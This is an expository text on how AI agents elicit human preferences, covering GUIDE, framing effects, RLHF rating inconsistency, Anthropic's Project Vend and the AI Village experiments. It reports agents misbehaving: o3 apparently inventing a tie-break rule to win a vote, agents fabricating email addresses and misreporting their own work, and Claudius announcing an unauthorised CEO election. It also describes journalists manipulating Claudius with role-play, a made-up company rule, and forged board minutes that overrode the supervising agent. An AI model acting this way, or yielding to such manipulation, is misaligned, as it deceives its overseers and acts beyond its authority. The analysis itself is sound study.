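Participants in that experiment had to work out for themselves what the agent needed to know, but an agent can also find this out by asking questions. Much of the current work on this approach goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Li, Tamkin and colleagues named it *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. In GATE, a language model writes its own questions, adapts them to the person's answers, and uses the conversation to predict what the person would decide.

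One experiment tested how well GPT-4 could learn the preferences of 388 people on three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Participants had five minutes to convey what they wanted. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked them open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted, or labelled ready-made examples. Afterwards everyone judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers.

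Questioning did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed, though many of the differences were too small to be sure of. Participants found it no more tiring than writing. On email addresses, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu.

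GPT-4 chose its questions without an explicit calculation, but Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to choose them in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. In their system, OPEN, a language model first lists the features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science. The statistical model then tracks how much each feature seems to matter to the user and picks the comparison that should reveal most about the user's preferences. With about 40 people in each condition, OPEN predicted article choices better than a language model that picked its own comparisons. Participants' own rankings of the features were a poor guide to what they chose, much like the instructions in the gambling experiment. One person who had answered open questions from a language model working without the statistical model complained that it seemed to have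 "its own 'agenda'".

### How GUIDE learns from an answer

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to more kinds of question and gives it better starting information. The system recommends investment portfolios. It assumes that how much a client likes a portfolio is a weighted sum of the portfolio's scores on several dimensions, such as risk, income and fees, and it tries to learn the weights.

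1. *Find the dimensions.* A developer supplies a starting list. During the first few turns, a language model proposes others that the client seems to care about, and GUIDE admits only those it can tie to measured features of the portfolios.
2. *Set a prior.* A prior is what the system believes about the weights before it has the client's answers. GUIDE holds 200 guesses, each a complete set of weights, and adjusts them with rules drawn from a national survey of investors. For example, if people over 55 mostly plan over shorter periods than average, a client of that age starts with that tilt. A developer can read, edit or delete every rule.
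3. *Choose a question.* GUIDE works out how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty, on average over the answers the client might give, and asks the one with the highest score. It also adjusts the scores to avoid types of question that have recently taught it little.
4. *Update.* Guesses that made the client's answer likely gain weight, and the others lose it.
5. *Stop and recommend.* When the guesses largely agree on how to rank the portfolios, GUIDE tries a few more comparisons to see whether its favorite changes. If it doesn't, GUIDE recommends it.

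The score in step 3 is the *expected information gain*:

gain(q) = H − Σ P(o) × H(o)

H is the entropy of the ranking, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when every guess ranks the portfolios in the same order. P(o) is the probability that the client gives answer o to question q, and H(o) is the entropy that would remain after that answer.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two kinds of client, cautious and adventurous, and the system gives a 60% chance that this one is cautious. It asks the client to choose between a steady portfolio and a growth portfolio. People don't always choose what suits them best, so GUIDE uses a formula in which they are more likely, but not certain, to choose the option they like better. Say that a cautious client would choose the steady portfolio 73% of the time and an adventurous one 27%.

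The client chooses the steady one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this client is cautious is now

(0.6 × 0.73) / (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27) = 0.438 / 0.546 ≈ 0.80.

If the client had chosen "growth", the probability would have fallen to about 0.36. The entropy was 0.97 bits before the question and would be 0.72 after "steady" or 0.94 after "growth". The expected entropy after the question is about 0.82 bits, so the question provides roughly 0.15 bits of information on average. A question that both kinds of client would answer the same way provides none, which fits the poor results from the easy gambles.

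Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, including a young risk-taker and a conservative retiree, with 50 simulated conversations for each. Claude Sonnet 5 played the client according to hidden weights. The researchers measured regret, the difference in value to the client between the best of 75 portfolios and the one recommended. They compared GUIDE with OPEN and with PEBOL, another 2024 method that combines a language model with Bayesian question selection.

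| Average regret after | 1 turn | 5 turns | 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons between portfolios only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Within five turns, GUIDE did far better than both earlier systems. The difference between GUIDE and plain language models was smaller: GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for the young risk-taker and the retiree, and did about as well for the others. The extra question types helped a little at first but hurt later. Tiwari and colleagues think that a late question of a different type can disturb an estimate that was already good, and that in real use GUIDE would normally have stopped asking questions by then.

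Much of GUIDE's early lead came from the survey data and the search for dimensions. Versions without either started with a regret above 0.44. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on other people's preferences. Its system learns which preferences tend to go together, asks a new user five questions and infers the preferences it didn't ask about. In tests on simulated users, it scored 80.8% for fit with their preferences, against 68.5% for a much larger model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

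Using other people's preferences as a starting point is efficient for a typical client but risky for an unusual one. If the system in the example had started with a 95% probability that the client was cautious, it would still put that probability at 88% after the client chose growth. The starting belief, or prior, may even come from the model itself. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a method in which a language model generates the prior from a short profile of the user, before it has seen any of the user's choices. With a strong prior and few questions, the final estimate mostly reflects the model's assumptions about people like the user, even though a real person answered every question.

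Simulated clients also make the task easier. GUIDE's clients had fixed weights, of the same form that GUIDE assumes, and could not discover halfway through that they cared about something else. When Bose and colleagues let simulated users elaborate on their answers, the model that had learned by trial and error began inventing earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. A real client might object to an invented statement, but might also answer a fair question differently depending on how the system words it. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

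### When the wording changes the answer

The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and had to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read these options:

- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
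- Programme B: a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

A second group of 155 read these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

A and C describe the same outcome, and so do B and D. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, A. In the second, only 22% chose C. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved reversed the majority. An agent that asked either question would have gotten a clear answer about how its user feels about risk, but the two answers would have contradicted each other.

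In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect large numbers of people's ratings and comparisons of a model's responses, then train the model to produce responses that people rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these ratings are not preferences. They searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person scored an AI's reply to "Hello" as 10, then 50, then 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls as 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version as 0.

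These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of reworded requests in the harmfulness dataset, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because people's ratings changed in both directions. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the rewording changed ratings mostly in one direction.

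A change in wording causes a framing effect, in the disease problem's sense, only if it pushes answers in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects outside the datasets by asking 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of reworded requests on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant in one of them (p = 0.025).

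Two pairs can show that a particular rewording mattered to a particular group, but very little about rewordings in general. If we treat the two as a random sample of possible rewordings, their reported standard deviation of 11.5 gives a 95% interval of about 103 points either side of the mean of 17.7, which is wider than the whole scale. The three pairs in the larger dataset shifted the average by 0, 1 and 15 points, a mean of about 5.

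The survey also reports that two of the 15 participants, about 13%, changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7 points. Even if those two had moved across the entire scale, the other thirteen would each have had to shift about five points in the same direction to produce that average. The two versions of the software question are also arguably different requests. One specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for "detailed steps", so a careful person might rate them differently.

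Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistency biases the training data. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But they measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with that person's ratings overall, so someone who carefully separates mild from serious privacy requests would also look inconsistent. They did not test whether filtering out raters who scored as inconsistent produces a better model.

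### Whether there was a preference to find

Researchers have argued for decades about what answers like these reveal. On one view, people often have no preference until a question makes them form one. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this *the construction of preference*, the title of a 1995 article. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. They offered people a gamble with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. If they had already ranked the gambles, their choices and prices should have matched. A plausible explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the prize when naming a price.

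On the other view, people have fairly stable preferences but report them badly. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many Americans gave different answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions again, and he concluded that these people had no real opinion. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey questions would produce the same pattern among people whose opinions never changed. After he corrected for this error, the respondents' opinions looked much more stable. OPEN and GUIDE follow this view in their mathematics, since both assume a fixed set of weights and treat surprising answers as noise.

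Each view explains some of the evidence better. The ratings of the two software requests swung widely but averaged out almost the same, which looks like noise around something stable. Li and colleagues also found that people who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the new cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. But they compared whole groups, so they could have missed cases where the questions pushed people in different directions. The disease problem is much harder to explain as noise, because random mistakes don't turn 72% into 22%. The kind of preference probably matters too. Most people already know whether they eat meat, but few have a settled view on how to trade certain deaths against probable ones.

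If the problem is mostly noise, asking more questions helps. If a cautious client gives the cautious answer 73% of the time, as in the example above, the majority answer to three separate questions would be right about 82% of the time. The agent can also add the client's observed choices to the same total.

Asking more questions doesn't help if their wording always favors the same answer. Suppose the wording alone decides half the answers, about as strong an effect as in the disease problem, and those clients choose the steady portfolio whatever their type. A cautious client now says "steady" 86.5% of the time and an adventurous one 63.5%. After hearing "steady", an agent that allowed for the wording would raise its estimate that the client is cautious from 60% to 67%, while an agent that took the answer at face value would raise it to 80%. If the client says "growth", both agents arrive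 at the same 36%, because the wording didn't encourage that answer. An answer that goes against the wording is therefore stronger evidence of a client's preferences than one that goes along with it. Likewise, a user's rejection of an agent's recommendation is stronger evidence than acceptance.

If the question creates the preference, there may be no prior preference to correct the answer towards. The agent can still ask in two different ways and check whether the answers agree. If they don't, it has learned that the user has no firm view, and the answer applies only to the current task, like the programmer's click on "recommended". The agent can also make it easy for the user to say "I don't know".

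Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, go further and argue that agents should help people form preferences. Someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the height of the ridges on the sole, and so can't say how much they want. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, nobody could answer every question about its features straight away. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

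Saracay and colleagues then had five leading models recommend clothes, films and books to simulated users who at first knew only a few of their own preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item in 94.3% of cases when it had their full preferences at the start, but in only 27.6% when it had five turns of conversation to draw them out. Because each simulated user had a target item from the start, the experiment could not show whether an agent might create a wrong preference instead of revealing an existing one. The 85% figure for real people doesn't show this either, because it counts anyone who named a preference after seeing the examples, and different examples might have led the same person to name a different one.

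Even a well-chosen question can make people check an AI's recommendations less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as planning a trip to New York. Half received an AI's recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned something the AI had asked about. People who have just told an agent what kind of hotel they like may be less likely to check that the one it found is within their budget.

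## An AI shopkeeper that took a staff vote: Anthropic's Project Vend

An agent that runs a shop hears mostly from customers, whom it doesn't work for. It needs to know what they want to buy, but it can't let them set the prices. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, and several of the agent's mistakes came from following the wrong people's wishes. In one case, staff voted on a name, and the agent announced that one of them had been elected head of the business.

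### The owner, the operators and the customers

Anthropic ran the experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was at first a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the first phase, according to Anthropic, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Willison quotes its instructions in the blog post *Project Vend*. They began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and gave it the task of generating profits.

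Anthropic owned the shop that Claude ran. Claude's operators were the people at Anthropic and Andon Labs who set it up and supervised it. They had told it to make a profit, so that was the goal it was meant to serve. The customers were Anthropic employees who had no say over the shop, but their requests were easy to mistake for the company's because they worked for it.

Andon Labs also had two roles. Its staff restocked the shelves, and it acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius that the wholesaler was Andon Labs. With what it knew, Claudius would have struggled to list its principals correctly.

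### The vote

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also added another agent to act as the shop's chief executive and keep Claudius to its targets. The staff voted on a name for this CEO, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tells what happened:

1. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg".
2. A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name. The colleague offered no evidence, but Claudius accepted the claim.
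3. The colleague then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir".
4. Claudius announced that Mihir had won election as the actual CEO of the business.
5. The project's overseers took control back and gave the job to the agent they had already lined up for it, Seymour Cash.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an employee persuaded Claudius that "Big Mihir" was the new elected manager. In Anthropic's account, however, the colleague asked only for a change of name, and Claudius itself went on to announce that a human had been elected chief executive. Claudius thus credited the staff with a decision that, as far as Anthropic reports, none of them had made. This fits the definition of laundering, although nothing suggests that Claudius meant to mislead anyone.

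Three things went wrong. First, Claudius counted a colleague's report of other people's votes as if they had voted themselves. In the formula act = f(answers(S, M, w)), it added answers that nobody had sent. If a dozen people had each posted a vote and the colleague's department had forty members, that one message would have outweighed the other votes by more than three to one. The colleague may have been telling the truth. People often report what their teams think, and an agent can reasonably treat "my team prefers Thursday" as evidence about the team. But in a vote each person counts once, so the agent has to hear from each of them. In the second phase, Claudius had a tool for creating and reading Google forms, and could have sent one to the staff.

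The question also changed after people had answered it. Someone who liked "Big Dawg" as a joke name for a piece of software had not voted for "Big Mihir", let alone for putting Mihir in charge. This change would have invalidated the result even if every reported vote had been real. An agent can correct a spelling mistake in a winning option without a new vote because the correction would not change anyone's answer, but here many people plainly would have answered differently.

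Finally, the voters had no authority to appoint a CEO. The overseers could let the staff pick a name, but they had kept the choice of CEO for themselves and had already made it. Even if Claudius had sent every employee a form asking "Who should run the shop?" and Mihir had won easily, the overseers could still have appointed Seymour Cash. The vote would have shown them whom the staff found funniest, or perhaps whom they trusted.

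The vote may not have decided the name either. Anthropic writes that it "named" the CEO Seymour Cash but doesn't say whether the name came from the ballot. If the overseers had chosen it beforehand, the vote lacked responsiveness too.

This is one anecdote, told by the company that ran the experiment, about employees who were enjoying themselves and trying to trip the agent up. It doesn't show how often agents miscount votes, but it is useful because the mistakes are visible, whereas a slightly biased menu could have passed unnoticed.

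### What the customers wanted

In its everyday trade, Claudius showed the same confusion about whom to obey. Customers were the best people to ask about what to stock, and they were good at telling it. When someone asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, Claudius quickly found two suppliers. One employee's joke request for a tungsten cube started a run of orders for metal objects, and another's suggestion led to a pre-order service for unusual items.

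Customers are poor guides to what they should pay. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, employees talked Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When someone pointed out that employees were 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

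A staff discount in such a shop cuts the price for nearly everyone. If Claudius bought a drink for $2 and sold it for $3, a 25% discount would reduce the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. The customers who asked for discounts were sincere, and Claudius was very responsive to them, but they had no standing to set its prices, since the owner had asked for profits.

Claudius did not grant every request. It refused orders for sensitive items. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Both the customer and the owner wanted that sale, so some of the losses came from poor business sense rather than confusion about whose preferences to follow.

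The CEO agent was partly a remedy for the giveaways. It set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Anthropic gives these changes after it arrived:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down about 80% |
| Items given away | down by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |

Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic doesn't report how many refunds there were, so we can't tell whether the shop saved money overall. Suppose it had been giving 100 discounts of $1 each and 10 refunds of $4 each. Cutting the discounts by 80% would save $80, but tripling the refunds would cost an extra $80 and cancel the saving.

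According to The Decoder, the shop earned steady weekly profits from October 2025. But Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the CEO, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to better tools and to a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed, but the CEO was clearly a weak check, since it approved eight requests in nine.

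### A board that never met

In November 2025 Anthropic installed a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* for three weeks, as a test in a setting it didn't control. The *Journal*'s Joanna Stern described the results in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published.

The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, on disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation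 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version had a newer model and Seymour Cash to supervise it, and for a while it refused price cuts. Long came back with a fake PDF that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the *Journal*'s employees. She added fake minutes of a board meeting that named people in the channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve things and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two discussed it, Seymour gave in and everything became free again.

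Somebody else reported the board's vote to Claudius, as with the votes of Mihir's supporters. But a company's board, unlike those supporters, can overrule its chief executive. If the minutes had been genuine, the question would have been clear and the voters would have had authority over it, so the agents only needed to check whether the meeting had taken place. They could have asked Andon Labs or Anthropic, but they asked each other, though neither agent had any information that Long hadn't supplied.

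The journalists were trying to break the system, so their success rate is weak evidence of how an agent would do among ordinary colleagues. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic sells. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the long history of messages had crowded out the agent's original instructions. Even so, an agent that takes polls at work will often receive claims like "the board has decided" or "everyone in sales agrees", most of them honest. It needs a way to check the important ones without assuming that every colleague is lying.

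### What developers tell their models about authority

Anthropic's constitution for Claude defines principals and separates them from others whose interests merely deserve consideration. It covers three kinds of principal, which Anthropic lists in its announcement as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

A customer of Claudius could count as either a user or an outside party. Someone who asks when the drinks will arrive is using the operators' service, much as any end user does, but someone who haggles over the price of a cube is closer to the buyer in Li and Shi's used-car example, whose wishes the seller's agent should hear without obeying. An operator could settle this with a sentence in the instructions, such as "customers may ask for anything, but only we can change the minimum price". Without one, a model trained to help whoever is talking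 to it will tend to treat the haggler as a user. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of the problems, because the agents made business decisions as "a friend who just wants to be nice" would.

The problem was worse because the customers worked for Anthropic. Anthropic is a principal in its own right, and here it also owned the shop, so an employee who wanted a discount could seem to speak for the company. But only the people a company has put in charge of a matter can speak for it on that matter, so someone in Anthropic's sales department has no more authority over the fridge than a visitor does.

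OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision keeps a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the examples in the October 2025 version are probably still a fair guide.

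Two of those examples from OpenAI resemble what happened to Claudius. In one, a developer has authorised a sales bot to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue, and a user orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The bot should decline, because the developer outranks the user. In the other, a user asks the assistant to follow the security steps on a company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page and added a step that switches off two-factor authentication. The assistant should point out the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them before doing anything. An agent that treated Long's PDF the same way would have checked with its operators first.

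The result of a vote is a harder case because the agent is supposed to act on it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an October 2025 change under which a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user intended and avoids unintended side effects. If the overseers had asked an agent to run a poll and use the winning name, the poll would have had authority over the name, but replacing the CEO with a human would have been an unintended side effect.

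The 2025 text also requires the agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue and when it must stop and ask. For the naming vote, two sentences would have been enough: "Collect one vote per person until Friday. The result decides only the CEO agent's name."

Neither company's rules explain what Claudius did, because Anthropic published its constitution after the vote and OpenAI's rules don't apply to Claude. Models also may not follow published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. A ranking of roles also helps only if the agent knows who holds each role, and Long lied about that.

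### Authority and ratification

Courts have decided for centuries when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under those rules, a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it, so Claudius was not an agent in the legal sense. But the law's distinctions fit the vote well, and they cover what happens after an agent oversteps more precisely than either company's rules do.

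An agent has *actual authority* to take an action if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that action. Claudius had actual authority to order drinks and price them. In the newsroom it could spend up to $80 on a purchase without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, so it would have needed somebody's approval for the PlayStation. Nobody with power over the shop had told it to let the staff elect a CEO, and the staff could not give it that authority by voting because they did not have it themselves.

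*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. That person's act can then bind the principal even without actual authority. Anthropic had put Claudius in charge of sales, so an employee who used one of its discount codes in good faith could fairly expect the shop to honour it. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire that person as its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. But putting Claudius in charge of sales didn't suggest that it could hire people, and another employee soon pointed out that it had no authority to do so.

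The belief must come from the principal's own words or conduct, so a person can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The colleague who reported the block vote claimed to speak for a whole department, but the department had done nothing to support the claim. Long's minutes don't establish apparent authority either, because no director had written or approved them. As a working rule, when someone claims to speak for others, an agent could look for a sign from those people that the claim is true.

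*Ratification* is approval after the fact. If a principal learns of an unauthorised act and approves it, in words or by conduct such as knowingly keeping the benefits, the law treats the act as authorised from the start. Anthropic's overseers instead rejected the shopkeeper's unauthorised act when they installed Seymour Cash.

Suppose they had been less attentive. Claudius reports that the staff have elected Mihir by a large majority, and an overseer replies "Fine by me." This would not be a binding ratification, because the principal must know the material facts, roughly those that could have changed the decision. The overseer doesn't know that much of the majority came from a single message, or that people had voted on a name, and could withdraw the approval on learning this. But principals who know that they lack the facts and approve anyway are bound, so an overseer who replied "I don't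 care how you counted, he can have the job" could not withdraw the approval on those grounds.

If Claudius had reported everything and the overseer had still said yes, Mihir would have been properly appointed CEO, but by the overseer rather than the staff. A principal's approval can authorize a decision, but it can't make a bad count reflect what the staff wanted.

The same goes for the manager of the team outing, who might reply "Great, thanks" on hearing that the team chose the cooking class. That reply shouldn't count as approval of what the agent did if the manager would have hesitated on learning how few people voted or which option the agent favoured. The manager needs those facts before replying, and preferably before the agent pays the deposit.

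## AI agents that surveyed strangers online: the AI Village

The staff who voted on a name for the shop's chief executive all worked for one company, so somebody could have checked who they were. An agent that posts a question on the open internet usually can't tell who saw it, who chose to answer, or whether a person wrote the replies. Agents have posted such questions in the AI Village, an experiment the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025.

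In the AI Village, models from several companies each get a computer with internet access and an email account, and they talk to one another in a group chat (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Staff give them a goal, usually a new one each week, and anyone can watch them work. Each agent reads its instructions, its own notes and the latest messages, then picks an action, such as a click or an email. It then sees a new screenshot and picks its next action. The Village began with four agents and now has more than fifteen.

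AI Digest's staff are the principals here because they set the goals. Viewers, donors and people who fill in surveys are outsiders, though in the first months the agents often treated a viewer's wish as an instruction.

### Visitors in the chat

Until August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in 30 days they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Viewers sometimes helped, for example by pointing out that an agent was writing to an email address it had made up. Viewers also got one Claude model to make an arcade game, another to watch cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach maths in Spanish. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the project's Twitter profile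 picture because one viewer suggested it. The respondents were whoever was in the chat, and a single message could change what an agent did.

Staff then closed the chat to viewers. In 2026 more capable agents ran a second fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders, and raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, partly because people could no longer join in and partly because an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The audience that distracted the agents in 2025 had also been their main source of donations. But there was only one fundraiser of each kind, and the two used different models and supported different charities, so nobody can say how much closing the chat reduced donations.

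Outsiders could still influence the agents in other ways. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, credits one supporter, Minuteandone, with several changes during the 2026 campaign. Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, reported broken links, complained that a thank-you letter generator was misleading, and suggested making a game. The suggestions were good and the agents were right to listen, but this didn't show that supporters in general wanted a game, since 17 people donated and most of the advice came from one person.

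Agents in the Village now need staff approval before they contact strangers. Staff introduced the rule because agents overestimated how much people would value their messages, or didn't consider it at all. Agents can still reply without approval to anyone who writes to them first. The rule protects the public from spam, but it also makes it much easier for agents to hear from volunteers than from a random sample.

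### Votes and sign-ups in the Village

AI Digest's published accounts describe only a few occasions when the agents asked people to choose something, and give no full vote count for any of them. The clearest case is an event in San Francisco's Dolores Park in June 2025, where 23 people came to hear an interactive story the agents had written (AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents organised it). At three points the audience chose between two continuations. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story aloud, recalls counting the first vote out loud so that the agents could follow it on the live stream. The winning branch led to a slide that made no sense, and the agents had to fix it while the audience waited.

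The last vote was unanimous, but the result of the second is less clear. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), another model-written summary, reports that the audience chose to trust the hero's friend Maya, while Schiavo's account seems to say that they chose to join the authorities.

Schiavo knew most of the people there, and many were interested in AI safety, so they would have been a poor sample of the public. The vote was still legitimate, even though the agents had written both options each time, because everyone present could vote and they were choosing a story they would hear themselves.

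A survey after the event was less open. Schiavo reports that the agents decided to hold a follow-up event with cake before asking people which flavour they preferred. Respondents could influence the flavour but had no way to say they didn't want cake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also made a poll for the original event with the online tool Mentimeter, but it never shared the link.

In early 2026 the agents were recruiting volunteers to clean up two parks. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports six sign-ups for Devoe Park in New York and three for Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. The agents postponed the San Francisco cleanup, partly because of those numbers and partly because the city wanted three to four weeks' notice. Sign-ups come only from people who are keen, which helped here because the agents needed to know who would turn up. Selection bias would have been a problem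 if they had used the sign-ups to judge which park the public most wanted cleaned.

The agents have also held votes among themselves, without human voters. In a vote for operations lead, the model o3 appeared to invent a tie-break rule that made it the winner, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes how the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 to choose the week's goal after a three-way tie and a run-off.

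### A survey with 39 replies

In September 2025 staff gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that Claude Opus 4.1 wanted 126 participants and 90 experimental conditions, which are different versions of the material participants see, used to compare their reactions. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* breaks the 90 down into 18 conditions, each in five scenarios. With 126 participants, each of the 18 would have had seven people.

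The agents recruited 39 people and then discovered that they had left out the experimental conditions. They had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year so they could sort people into groups, but they never built the sorting step. The digit alone could not have filled 18 groups, because it has only ten possible values. Everyone had answered the same questions, so the agents had no groups to compare.

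Claude 3.7 Sonnet recruited most of the participants through a large email campaign and then a Twitter post. It had made up most of the email addresses. Opus 4.1 wrote to more than 25 professors at leading American universities and got almost no response. Other attempts to recruit people failed because the agents could not get past sign-up checks or sites had banned them.

AI Digest's page on the project is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may be inaccurate. It agrees with Tekofsky's account on the 126, the 39 and the missing conditions. Only the summary describes the 39, as mostly men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees. That is plausible for people who follow AI agents on Twitter, but the evidence is weak. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* warns that models wrote such summaries without seeing inside the agents' computer sessions, and that agents sometimes misreport what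 they did. The description may therefore rest on an agent's own report in the chat. AI Digest offers the full records to researchers on request.

Staff intervened before the survey went out. Tekofsky writes that the agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they had. Because the Village is public, the agents had to warn people that anyone could read their answers. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey that promised payment and mentioned an ethics board, but never showed it to anyone.

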